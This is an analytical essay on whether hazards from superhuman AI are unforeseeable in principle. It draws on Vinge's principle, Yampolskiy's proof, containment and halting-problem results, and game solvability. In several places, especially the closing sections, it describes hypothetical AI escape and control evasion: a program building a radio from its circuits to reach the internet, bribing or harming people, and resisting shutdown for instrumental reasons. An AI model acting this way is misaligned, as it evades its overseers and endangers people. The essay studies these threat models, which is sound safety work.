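# Whether hazards from superhuman AI systems are unforeseeable in principle

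## What would it mean for a hazard to be unforeseeable?

Engineers who build dangerous machinery usually begin their safety work by listing what could go wrong. The companies that develop the most capable AI systems similarly list ways a system might cause a catastrophe, test the system for signs of each, and prepare protective measures in case those signs appear. Some writers on AI safety expect this method to fail once a system is smarter than the people who made it, because it will find courses of action they did not anticipate, some of them dangerous. The strongest version of this claim is that the resulting hazards are unforeseeable in principle, meaning that more time, staff and imagination would not have put them on the list.

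"Unforeseeable" can mean several things, though, and the claim is close to trivial on some readings and very alarming on others.

### The basic terms

Safety engineers define a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, want AI developers to use such terms as consistently as older industries do. For an AI system, a hazard is something the system could do or cause that would lead to serious harm, such as coaching an amateur through making a chemical weapon.

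A threat model describes who or what could cause harm, by which means, and against what. Feakins and colleagues note that AI researchers use the phrase roughly where a safety engineer would say "hazardous event". In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Holden Karnofsky builds a threat model around chemical and biological weapons. The attacker has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no training in the field. He uses an AI model in place of an expert adviser to attack the public on a catastrophic scale.

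A trigger is an observable sign, such as a test result, that obliges a developer or a government to act. Karnofsky calls it a tripwire, and his example is the ability to advise that amateur well enough to give him a substantial chance of success, say above 10 percent. Nobody can run that experiment for real, so developers use easier tests, such as chemistry and biology questions. A model that does badly on these is unlikely to be a good adviser.

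An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated protective measure if a stated trigger occurs. Here the developer promises to release a model with this ability only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice. It also promises to store the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which are needed to run a copy) where terrorists are very unlikely to get them. AI companies began publishing such commitments in late 2023.

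An enumerated threat model protects only against the dangers written on its list. A statute can have this form. California SB 53 (2025), which regulates the developers of the largest models, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property loss, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type:

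- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

Suppose an AI system traded shares lawfully, with its owner's permission, and wiped out two billion dollars of other people's savings. The loss would be large enough to meet the statute's threshold but, on a plain reading, would still fall outside the definition.

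Such lists come largely from brainstorming and from records of past problems. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes one standard technique, hazard identification, as structured brainstorming early in a project, and points to public catalogues such as MITRE's ATLAS, which collects tactics for attacking AI systems. Some developers go further. Meta writes threat scenarios for each catastrophic outcome on its list and maps the causal pathways that could lead there, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The same review records a commitment by Anthropic to make a compelling case that it has mapped the "most likely and consequential threat models", rather than all of them.

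### The argument in steps

The argument against relying on such lists has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI system smarter than its designers has options that the designers have not thought of.
2. Some of those options would cause serious harm.
3. A list of hazards covers only what its authors thought of.
4. Therefore the list will miss some of the harm that the system could cause.

*Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015), an article on the explanatory website Arbital, gives the usual reason for believing that a superhuman AI would have options we have not imagined. An agent is cognitively uncontainable when we cannot hold all of its possible strategies in mind. The classic example is an agent more intelligent than we are, because if we could predict its every choice, we could do as well by copying it.

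The harm in some of the options is easiest to see when a designer has described a goal carelessly. In *Missing the weird alternative*, the designer thinks "produce smiles" would be a fine goal, because making people happy is good and produces smiles. But regular doses of heroin would produce more smiles, and so would turning all the matter within reach into tiny molecular smiley faces.

The conclusion concerns what the system *could* do. To expect actual harm, one must also assume that the system, or somebody using it, would have a reason to take one of the missing options. The reasoning is also weak in its use of the phrase "thought of". The designers of a bank vault have not thought of every tool a thief might bring, but the walls stop most of those tools anyway. If the unimagined options are particular moves and the entries on the list are broad categories, the list can cover all of those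 moves even though the designers never thought of any of them.

*Declare and Justify* (2024) presents a more careful version of the argument to regulators. A developer who relies on tests of its next model assumes that it has considered every relevant threat vector, or route to harm. To justify this, the developer would need either a complete list of the routes or a robust argument that the new model will be unable to exploit any route missing from the list. The paper accepts that developers might one day be able to do this for misuse by humans, though not with current threat modelling. It considers the task infeasible for systems that act autonomously, because nobody has a method for predicting when a model will become able to use a route that evaluators overlooked. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) makes the same distinction,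 arguing that evaluators who put in enough effort can assess certain misuse risks but cannot robustly assess the risks from autonomous systems.

### Four levels of foresight

People can foresee a hazard more or less exactly. For example, someone who worries about a burglary at home can be right at any of four levels of precision, and each level supports a different kind of precaution.

| Level of foresight | What the householder expects | A precaution that fits |
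|---|---|---|
| The act | At two on Tuesday morning a man will climb through the bathroom window and take the ring from the top drawer | A police officer waiting in the bathroom |
| The method | A thief will come in through a window | Window locks |
| The kind of harm | A thief will get in somehow and take valuables | A safe, an indoor motion alarm, theft insurance |
| Bare expectation of a surprise | Something will go wrong with the house that is on nobody's list | Savings, a neighbour with a key |

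Foreseeing a specific act includes foreseeing its method and the kind of harm, but someone can foresee the method and the kind of harm without foreseeing the act. A householder can be fairly safe without foreseeing either the method or the act, because a motion alarm also detects a thief who came down the chimney.

The argument about AI is almost certainly true as a claim about acts, but this does not matter much, because people can guard against acts they cannot predict. Householders lock their doors without knowing what a burglar will do. The argument is more serious as a claim about methods, because a test has to be a test for something in particular. An evaluator who checks whether a model can coach amateurs in making weapons learns very little about a route to mass death that involves no amateurs. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) lists "unknown threat models" as a limitation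 of testing because the pathways to extreme risk are hard to anticipate, especially when a highly capable model could find creative strategies of its own.

Some writers seem to mean that the kind of harm is unforeseeable. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) describes harms that are unknown and "possibly even inconceivable", and *Dark Speculation* (2025) holds that many potential harms from frontier AI have neither happened nor been meaningfully imagined. If that were true of all such harms, it would be the worst case, because a planner could not say what the precautions were supposed to prevent. It is also the version that most needs further argument, because the harms people fear most are old ones (death, injury, ruin, subjection), and California's legislators were able to set a threshold in casualties and dollars.

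The argument that these hazards are unforeseeable cannot rule out expecting a surprise without knowing what it will be, because anyone who accepts its conclusion already expects some hazard that no one has listed.

A defender of lists might respond by writing broad entries, such as the clause in SB 53 about evading control, which covers escapes by methods no legislator imagined. This answers the argument as it applies to drafting, but it helps less with testing. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can evade control still has to choose particular methods to test for, and can't choose ones they haven't imagined.

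### How negligence law picks a level

Courts have had to decide how much must be foreseeable, because in the law of negligence a careless defendant is liable only for harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen. Under the British rule, the kind of harm must be foreseeable, but the precise way it comes about need not be. The standard authority is *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), an appeal from Scotland to the House of Lords, then the highest court for such cases.

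On 8 November 1958, Post Office workmen in Edinburgh left for a tea break without closing a manhole nine feet deep, which was covered by a tent and surrounded by lit paraffin lamps. Two boys, aged eight and ten, went into the tent to explore and took a lamp down the hole. After they had climbed out, the younger boy tripped over the lamp and knocked it back in. Paraffin leaked from the lamp, vaporised and caught fire. The explosion sent flames about thirty feet into the air, and the boy fell into the hole and was severely burned. The experts agreed that nobody would have expected the lamp to cause such an explosion.

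The Scottish courts found for the Post Office, with one judge dissenting, because they described the accident as an explosion, which was unforeseeable. All five Law Lords disagreed on the same facts. A child who plays with a paraffin lamp may well burn himself, as this boy did, and Lord Guest treated the explosion as only one of the ways in which burning can happen. Lord Reid reasoned that the lamp was a known source of danger and that its unpredictable behaviour was no defence. The Post Office could have escaped liability only if the damage had differed *in kind* from what was foreseeable. Lord Pearce said that requiring more precision would be unfair to the injured, since "the facets of misadventure are innumerable".

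Judges have continued to disagree about how broad a "kind" of damage is. In *Jolley v Sutton* (2000), as summarised on the study site e-lawresources, some boys jacked up a rotting boat to work on its underside, and the jack went through the wood. The Court of Appeal thought it foreseeable that small children would play on the boat and fall through, but not that older boys would try to repair it. The House of Lords described the risk more broadly, as children meddling with the boat and getting hurt, and on that description the accident was foreseeable. Oxford University Press warns students in a teaching note that the answer depends on how they describe the kind of damage.

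In the manhole case, Lord Reid also observed that if the workmen had done what they ought to have done, there would have been no accident. If the Post Office had posted a watchman to prevent falls and ordinary burns, he would have kept the boys away from the explosion too. Karnofsky defends if-then commitments in a similar way. He admits that the important risks may include some "that no one has thought of yet", but many different threat models call for similar measures, such as strong security for model weights, and he finds it plausible that these would also help against dangers nobody has foreseen.

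The comparison has two limits. A court chooses its description of the hazard after the accident, knowing what happened, while a developer has to choose one beforehand. A superhuman AI system might also look for ways around its safeguards, which paraffin vapour does not do.

### In principle and in practice

A hazard is unforeseen in practice if nobody foresaw it, and unforeseeable in principle if no human could have foreseen it, whatever the effort. The heroin and the smiley faces are at most unforeseen in practice. A designer may well overlook them, but somebody else thought of them and wrote them down, and *Missing the weird alternative* treats the oversight as a habit of mind that needs a psychological explanation.

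A fair amount of the literature seems to describe limits in principle when it is describing limits in practice. *Dark Speculation* denies that anyone can fully enumerate the relevant events, then recommends that experts construct hypothetical disasters systematically and imaginatively. This advice makes sense only if many of the harms that nobody has imagined yet are imaginable. *Declare and Justify* rules out complete coverage for autonomous systems because the methods are lacking, but people might invent them. Barnett and Thiergart call the limitations of evaluations fundamental, but add that they cannot be overcome "within the current paradigm".

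Yudkowsky's notion of *strong* cognitive uncontainability comes closer to a claim that hazards are unforeseeable in principle. An agent has this property when it can succeed by means that we would not recognise as workable even if we saw them in advance. His example is somebody in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. This person could understand running river water over a surface, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because they lack the facts that explain why the machine cools anything. They and their neighbours would not have thought of it themselves, however long they brainstormed.

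Even here the obstacle is missing knowledge, which people did eventually acquire. With several more centuries of physics, the air conditioner was foreseeable, so "whatever the effort" has to mean whatever effort forecasters can make before the hazard arrives. Foreseeability also depends on the level of detail required, since someone baffled by the sketch can still understand the idea of a cool room.

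Whether a hazard is foreseeable also depends on who is trying to foresee it and what tools they have. Yudkowsky defines uncontainability "relative to us", and gives the example of a novice who cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do. A novice who can consult a second strong program can foresee some of those moves. Similarly, people might be unable to foresee a hazard unaided but able to foresee it with AI systems that search for it or supply the missing facts in a form people can check. An argument from the limits of the human mind covers only the unaided case. Extending it to people with AI help would require showing that the AI systems fail too, or that people could not use what they found.

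The numbered argument's conclusion, that the list will miss something, holds whether nobody happened to think of a hazard or nobody could have. But the remedy differs. If people have not looked hard enough, a developer can pay for a more thorough search by humans or machines. If the hazard is unforeseeable in principle, at the level at which the developer wrote the list, a longer list will not catch it and the developer needs another kind of protection.

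## Can anyone predict what a smarter agent will do?

The case for unimagined options rests largely on the claim that nobody can predict every choice a more intelligent agent will make. Writers have supported this claim with an anecdote about science fiction, a rule about chess and a formal proof. Some add a theorem about computer programs that makes prediction look even more hopeless. These arguments differ considerably in what they show to be unpredictable.

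### From a rejected story to a rule about chess

In the 1960s Vernor Vinge, a mathematician who wrote science fiction, published "Bookworm, Run!", a story about a chimpanzee with computer-boosted intelligence. Vinge never wrote the obvious sequel, about the first human to get the same treatment. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes Vinge's recollection that a straightforward extrapolation of technology had led him to the edge of an abyss. He expected real history to reach the same edge once greater-than-human intelligence existed, and he called that point a singularity.

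The author's difficulty is easy to see. A novelist can assert that a character is a genius, but to show the genius at work the novelist has to supply the brilliant plan, and any plan the novelist can supply is one that the novelist could think of. (Authors do get round this a little by taking their time. They can spend a month on a retort that the character produces in a second.)

Eliezer Yudkowsky turned the difficulty into a general rule about agents. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well by making those moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so without a machine's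 help they could not always have predicted what it would play.

The programmers still knew a lot about the program. They had written the procedure it used to compare moves, so they knew it would steer towards positions it rated highly and would try to win. Yudkowsky calls this state of mind Vingean uncertainty. As we come to think a program is more capable, we become less sure of its next action and more sure of the result. He explicitly rejects the idea that we can know nothing about beings smarter than ourselves, so his principle is much weaker than Vinge's picture of a world that passes beyond human understanding.

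### The same forecast of moves, opposite forecasts of the winner

A person can be unsure of every move in a game and still be sure of how it ends, even though the moves determine the ending. Arbital explains this with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue.

Suppose you are playing Deep Blue, it has 20 legal moves, and you have no idea which it will choose, so you give each a probability of 5 percent. This forecast is uninformative but well calibrated. Exactly one of the 20 moves will occur, so the things you call 5 percent likely happen 5 percent of the time. Now suppose you play RandomBlue instead, which picks each move at random using the probabilities you would have given for Deep Blue in that position. Your forecast of its next move is therefore the same as for Deep Blue, even though you expect Deep Blue to beat you and RandomBlue to lose pieces needlessly.

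Some invented numbers show where the difference comes from. Suppose that on each of five turns, only two of the 20 available moves avoid a lost position. You can't tell which two, but Deep Blue's search always finds one of them. You still assign each move a 5 percent probability, whichever machine you face. RandomBlue has a one in ten chance of picking a good move each turn, so it survives all five turns with probability (1/10)⁵, or one in 100,000, while Deep Blue always survives.

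For RandomBlue, the 5 percent is the chance that a lottery picks the move, regardless of the move's quality. For Deep Blue, it reflects your own ignorance of which moves are good, but you also know that Deep Blue picks moves *because* they are good. That knowledge is about how the moves relate to the result, and it isn't included in a list of probabilities for the next move. A player who could work out every consequence of the rules of chess wouldn't need it, because they would already know which moves were good.

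A surprising move also has opposite implications depending on which of the two opponents plays it. Suppose you gave a move only a 1 percent chance because it seems to lose the queen. If RandomBlue plays it, you take the queen and expect to win sooner than you had thought. If Deep Blue plays it, Deep Blue must have rated it above the move you thought best, so you have probably missed something and your prospects are worse than you believed.

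Kasparov may have run into this problem in his 1997 match against Deep Blue. According to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, one of the machine's designers said that a glitch in the first game kept it from selecting any move it had analysed, so it played one at random. Kasparov reportedly took the move for deep strategy. He won that game, but by some accounts the shock made him play too cautiously afterwards. He lost the second game, drew three and lost the sixth, according to *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, a history on Chess.com. The psychological part of the story is speculation, but if the designer's account is right, Kasparov reasonably mistook a random move for strategy. People who watch a capable AI system do something strange will face the same ambiguity, since a bug and a good plan can look alike from outside.

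### What stays predictable

Forecasting the result requires knowing what the agent is trying to achieve and whether it is strong enough to achieve it. In 1997, everyone knew that Deep Blue would try to win, but expert commentators misjudged its strength. According to EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess*, they unanimously predicted an easy victory for Kasparov, and one expected him to win every game.

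On the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer the question "Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?" with "In some respects, but not in every respect." They could not predict the moves of Stockfish 17, a current chess program, but could easily predict the winner. Similarly, they expect that as AI systems acting in the real world get smarter, their actions will become harder to predict, but it will become easier to predict that they will achieve their goals.

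A forecast that a smarter agent will achieve its goals is useful to a safety planner only if somebody knows what those goals are. Programmers choose a chess program's goal when they write the program. But the developers of an AI system trained on human text and then rewarded for completing tasks may not know what goals the training has produced. If they don't, they can learn little from the forecast about what harm to expect.

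We can predict some of an agent's behavior without knowing its final goal. Arbital gives the example of finding a giant alien machine. We could guess from its metal pipes that the builders wanted something that kept its shape, and from its superconducting cables that they wanted to move electricity efficiently, even if we didn't know what the electricity was for. Agents with very different goals need many of the same things to achieve them, a tendency known as instrumental convergence, so we may be more certain of an agent's subgoals than of its final goals. More energy and computing power would help an AI system achieve almost any ambitious goal, and almost all such goals would fail if it were switched off. Someone who knows nothing else about the system can still list resource-gathering and resistance to shutdown as possible hazards.

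We can also rule some things out. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that no machine, however intelligent, will break the laws of physics or compute something that no ordinary computer could compute given enough time and memory. These limits still allow a wide range of behavior.

Vinge's principle rules out foreseeing every act of a smarter agent. Whether it also rules out foreseeing the agent's methods depends on how detailed the forecast is. The principle relies on the forecaster being able to copy what they predict, so it applies to any forecast complete enough to carry out, such as a working plan for an air conditioner. It doesn't rule out the forecast "some device will cool this house", which is too vague to carry out. Entries on hazard lists are usually this vague.

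### Yampolskiy's proof, line by line

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, tried to turn the copying argument into a theorem. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently predict" which specific actions a system will take to achieve its objectives, even when we know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction:

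1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions as the superintelligence.
3. So that person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
5. This is a contradiction, so no person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.

The weakest part of the argument is the inference that anyone who makes the same decisions as a smarter agent must be equally smart. A schoolchild with the answer key can give the same answers as the examiner without knowing any mathematics. Likewise, if a superintelligence truthfully announced its plans every morning, people could predict its decisions for the day and copy many of them without becoming any smarter.

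Giving the predictor more time causes the same problem. A reader who commented on the Arbital article asked whether we could predict Deep Blue's exact moves by running all its computations by hand, on paper. In principle we could, but Deep Blue could examine 200 million positions a second, and a person who needed one minute for each would take about 380 years, without sleep, to reproduce one second of its computation. The person would then have an exact prediction but would still be a poor chess player.

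Yampolskiy could reply that being smart includes being quick and working unaided. This repairs the inference but weakens the conclusion to the claim that no unaided person can predict all of a superintelligence's decisions as fast as it makes them. Arbital's statement of Vinge's principle already includes the words "without machine aid". But a developer has plenty of machine aid. If the program involves no randomness, a second copy running on the same inputs will produce the same output, and the developer can read it before the first copy acts. In practice, the same inputs are hard to supply, because the system will encounter situations that the developer didn't think to simulate.

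The proof also doesn't rule out forecasts that name several possible acts. Someone who correctly predicts that Deep Blue will play one of three moves can't copy it, because they don't know which of the three it will choose. Such a forecast can be enough for safety. A guard who knows that a prisoner will leave by one of three doors can lock all three. Yampolskiy himself accepts that better-than-chance predictions are possible.

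In some chess positions, the best move is obvious. If Deep Blue can give checkmate on its next move, a beginner can predict what it will play. Such cases don't contradict Yampolskiy's definition, because it includes the word "consistently", but that word makes the claim weak. It means only that a person will get at least one decision wrong. The proof doesn't establish how many or which, and it is compatible with a person who foresees every harmful decision and misses some harmless ones.

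For this reason, Yampolskiy's conclusion that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility" does not follow from the proof. Deep Blue was unpredictable but endangered nobody, because it could only choose chess moves. To show that unpredictability is dangerous, he needs a further premise, that some of the unpredicted acts are harmful and nothing stops them. A later paper by Haider similarly makes it easy to prove that complete control is impossible, by defining it as full predictability of an AI system's actions together with total adherence to safety requirements, a degree of control that few engineers have over anything.

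Yampolskiy proposes measuring unpredictability as the change in an observer's beliefs after seeing what the system does, and estimating it roughly from the gap in intelligence between the observer and the system. But the RandomBlue example shows that surprise at the moves alone cannot measure intelligence. An observer who assigns a 5 percent probability to each of 20 moves gains log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information from seeing the move, whether it was chosen by a champion or picked at random.

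Yampolskiy is more helpful when he collects the replies to Vinge. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought we could predict that a superintelligence would spread through space in a sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that several competing ones would behave in some respects as economic theory expects. Michael Nielsen proposed using physical law to rule out possible futures. Yampolskiy also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld's work on cellular automata, simple grid-based programs whose detailed behaviour one can often learn only by running them. They found that even some of these are predictable at a coarser level of description. With both Bostrom's sphere and these automata, someone can forecast the large-scale pattern without predicting the individual steps, so a proof that the individual steps are unpredictable doesn't rule out such forecasts.

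### Could a program check another program for harm?

People who cannot predict a smarter agent on their own might be able to with help from machines. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that this help is also limited, because no program can decide in every case whether a superintelligence will harm people.

Their starting point is the halting problem, the question of whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop. The answer is often easy to find, but not always. For example, a program could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. It will stop only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and mathematicians have not settled that conjecture, which dates from 1742. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can give the right answer for all programs and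 inputs.

Alfonseca and colleagues show that a general checker for harm would be such a procedure:

1. Suppose we have a program called Harm. Given any program and its input, it always finishes and answers correctly whether running that program would harm humans.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I in isolation and then, if T ever stops, carries out some action that harms humans.
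3. HaltHarm harms humans if T stops on I. If T never stops, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful action.
4. So when Harm tells us whether HaltHarm is harmful, it also tells us whether T stops on I.
5. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem. Since nothing can, Harm cannot exist.

If T were the Goldbach program, the checker would also settle a 280-year-old question in number theory. Alfonseca and colleagues extend the result to superintelligence by assuming that such a machine could simulate any program and that it could take at least one harmful action. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem in general.

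The proof is sound, but it rules out only a checker that correctly judges both harmful and harmless programs. In the paper's definition, a machine is containable if a control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". An overseer can do without the requirement to allow every harmless program. Imagine a checker that spends an hour looking for a proof that a program is safe, lets the program run if it finds one, and otherwise blocks it. This checker always finishes, and if its proofs are valid and its definition of harm is right, it never lets a harmful program through. It will block many harmless programs, including every HaltHarm in which T runs forever but nobody can prove it. The positive error rate that Alfonseca and colleagues say we must accept in practice when judging whether a machine is harmful may therefore consist entirely of wrongful refusals.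 The time limit also answers Iyad Rahwan, one of the paper's authors, who calls the containment algorithm "unusable" in Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, because a checker that runs out of time can block the program.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, describe a filter of this kind. They accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned, meaning here that all its outputs meet a stated standard. But an ordinary neural network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its calculation, so a second program, the judge, can inspect each output and replace any that fails its test with a harmless dummy. The filtered system therefore always meets the judge's standard. Checking the network in advance on every possible input is also possible in theory, but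 an input of *L* bits has 2^*L* possible values, which is more than 10²⁴⁰ for a message of 100 characters at 8 bits each. The guarantee no longer holds if the network is put in a loop, as the builders of AI agents do, because the loop may never end. Melo and colleagues would restore it with a counter that forces the whole system to stop after a set number of steps.

They admit that the main difficulty is writing the judge. A judge that compares outputs with a catalogue of known harms will approve a harm that nobody has listed, and the proof that the system satisfies the judge will still be valid. Alfonseca and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming a precise notion of harm is available. Neither the theorem nor the filter helps anyone discover what counts as harm.

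A second reply is that a question that is undecidable for programs in general may still be answerable for a particular program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and ends, which is entirely predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. A developer wants to know about one particular system, and can design it to be easier to analyse.

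Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this. They agree that some programs are predictable and that engineers verify software for uses such as train scheduling. But they think that verification works only for tightly restricted programs, and that a machine able to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change could not be restricted that tightly. CSER answers that a machine can be very capable without running arbitrary programs, as humans are. A person with pencil and paper could carry out any program, but people choose what to do for reasons, and nobody calls them unpredictable in principle because of what they could carry out. CSER does not claim that advanced systems will be predictable in practice.

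Prediction is difficult in practice, as Alfonseca and colleagues show with "busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. In 1989 two researchers found a machine with only five internal states that runs for 47,176,870 steps. When Alfonseca's paper appeared in 2021, nobody had proved that this machine was the champion, because researchers had not managed to analyze about 40 rival machines. An online collaboration completed the proof in 2024. People could therefore settle each of these cases even though no general method exists, but it took them 35 years for machines far simpler than any AI system.

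The paper's further claim, that we may be unable to tell whether a machine is superintelligent, has weaker support. It relies on Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to properties of what a program computes. Fox objects that intelligence also depends on how efficiently a program produces its results. A ChatGPT that took a year to answer each question would seem much less intelligent, however good the answers. Rice's theorem does not cover efficiency, so Fox considers the question open.

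The harm result concerns only whether any harm will occur, not which acts or methods would cause it. It applies only to a procedure that must be right about every program. If it applied to a particular AI system, it would be far more worrying than Vinge's principle. The result also has nothing to do with intelligence, since HaltHarm is only two lines long. The theorem held for the computers of the 1950s and holds for today's phones, so it gives no reason to expect hazards to become unforeseeable when AI systems overtake their designers.

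### Popper and tomorrow's knowledge

An argument by the philosopher Karl Popper applies more directly to methods. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he claimed to have shown that nobody can predict the future course of human history, "for strictly logical reasons". Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* explains that he was targeting the belief, which he attributed to Marxists among others, that scientific laws of history allow such predictions. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that we cannot predict by scientific methods what we will come to know, because if we knew tomorrow's discoveries today, we would already have made them. So we cannot predict history, at least where it depends on new knowledge.

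This resembles the argument about Deep Blue, with a discovery in place of a move. The blogger naimisha_forest notes in *Can we predict the future course of history?* that Popper did not regard the short version as a logical proof. His full proof, published in 1982, concerns any scientific predictor, human or machine, that tries to predict "its own future results". It therefore leaves open whether one predictor could foresee another's discoveries, as a teacher can foresee what a pupil will learn next term. The teacher already has the knowledge, however, and people would not have that advantage over an AI system that was ahead of them in science. Popper's limit would also apply to the system itself, so it could not give a developer a complete list of the strategies it might ever use if some of them depended on discoveries it had yet to make.

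Popper's argument rules out foreseeing a method in working detail when the method depends on knowledge that nobody has. It does not apply to hazards that depend only on existing knowledge, which may be most of those that matter in the near term. Popper also did not think his argument excluded every forecast about society, since he accepted that scientific laws can rule out some events and that a theory can predict what will happen under stated conditions.

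People can foresee a kind of harm long before they can foresee the method. H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free* described aeroplanes destroying cities with "atomic bombs", 24 years before anyone discovered nuclear fission. Wells wrongly imagined that the bombs would burn continuously for days, and he could not have told an engineer how to build a real one.

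## When can a smarter agent's options be listed?

How many of a smarter agent's options people can list depends on the agent's environment as well as its intelligence. Anyone who knows the basic strategy of tic-tac-toe can draw against any opponent, however intelligent, because the game has few enough lines of play for a person to check them all. A general planning a war cannot check all of the enemy's options, even if the enemy is no smarter than he is.

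Arbital's full definition makes cognitive uncontainability relative to a domain, so the same agent can be uncontainable in one domain and containable in another. For example, a novice who can't predict a strong chess program's moves can still be sure that it won't knock over the board.

A program that is less competent than people overall can still surprise them by searching a part of the option space where they seldom look. Arbital suggests reading most anecdotes about surprising algorithms this way.

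### From tic-tac-toe to Go

Yudkowsky calls a domain rich relative to our intelligence if its options are too many and too irregular for us to find all the best strategies, and if the rules we know don't let us easily prove that a given event won't happen or that a given goal can't be achieved. If we can find those strategies or easily prove such limits, the domain is narrow.

The irregularity of an agent's options matters as much as their number. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three stones from a heap of a million, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The number of possible games has more than a quarter of a million digits. But the player who moves second can always win, even against a superintelligence, by bringing the total removed in each round to four.

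Nobody has found a shortcut like this for checkers, so a team at the University of Alberta had to search. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) describes the project, which began in 1989 and used more than 200 processors at its peak. The team worked backwards from the end of the game to compute the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. They also searched forwards from the opening, following lines of play until the result was certain. They could skip most positions because proving that White can draw requires only one good reply to each of Black's moves. The forward search covered roughly 10¹⁴ positions, or about one for every five million in the game.

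The team found an explicit strategy that guarantees at least a draw against any opponent, including one far more intelligent than the team itself. Nobody could memorise the strategy, so a player would need a computer's help to follow it. It includes an answer to every legal move that can arise, so it handles any trap such an opponent might set, even though nobody has listed those traps.

Takizawa (2023) announced a similar result for Othello in *Othello is Solved*, though others contest it. Chess is much larger. In *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 × 10^44*, Tromp (2025) estimated its size by starting with a set of arrangements certain to contain every legal position. He drew two million of them at random and, with help from others, found that about one in 18 could arise in a real game. Go has at most 3³⁶¹ positions, according to the online mathematics encyclopedia MathWorld,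 because each of the 361 points on the board is empty, black or white. In *Combinatorics of Go*, Tromp and Farnebäck (2016) computed the exact number of legal positions, which is a little over one percent of that limit.

| Setting | Legal positions | Has anyone solved it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 5,478 | Yes, a draw; a person can check this by hand |
| Checkers | 5 × 10²⁰ | Yes, a draw from the normal starting position |
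| Othello | 10²⁸ | Contested claim of a draw |
| Chess | 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ | No, apart from endings with seven or fewer pieces |
| Go | 2.1 × 10¹⁷⁰ | No, apart from small boards such as 7 × 7 |
| The open world | Nobody knows how to count them | No |

Chess is too large for anyone to search completely, but we can still answer some questions from its rules alone. A player with only a king can't give checkmate, so even the strongest program can't checkmate a beginner who has captured everything but its king.

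Whether a domain is rich therefore depends partly on what we are worried about. Chess is rich for us until late in the game if we want to know who will win, because we can neither search every possible continuation nor prove a limit on where they can lead. But it is very narrow if we want to know whether anyone will get hurt, since no sequence of legal moves injures anybody.

### The same game in a room

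That last claim is true of chess only if chess is treated purely as a set of rules. In *Logical game*, Yudkowsky imagines a universe that consists only of a chessboard and two players, where the rules of chess are the laws of physics. He classes this "logical" chess as not rich, which makes sense if the concern is what might happen off the board. Chess in a real room is rich because the players can do more than move pieces.

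Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists ways to win a real match. A player could choose moves especially likely to fool this particular opponent, or could annoy him, bribe him with candy, drug him or shoot him. The player could also switch the pieces while nobody is looking, bribe the referees, or sabotage the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated. In a much more exotic example, a machine could make badly designed circuits act as a radio, get onto a nearby wireless network, and build a smarter agent on the internet that remakes the world to look as though the machine had won. The last option is to find an entirely different way to get whatever winning was supposed to achieve.

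A tournament organiser would recognise most of these methods. Somebody wrote them all down, so they can't be examples of options that nobody could have imagined. But the list shows how badly the rulebook describes what a player in a room can do. A chess program that could only choose moves couldn't use any of these methods, but a system with a network connection and a budget might be able to use several.

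Even tic-tac-toe becomes rich in this sense if the computer playing it can affect anything outside the game. In Arbital's example, a program turns some of its transistors into a wireless transmitter, escapes onto the internet, and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human player in the face. Yudkowsky therefore uses the abstract rules of tic-tac-toe, with no physical computer involved, as his example of an indisputably narrow domain.

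### The evolved radio

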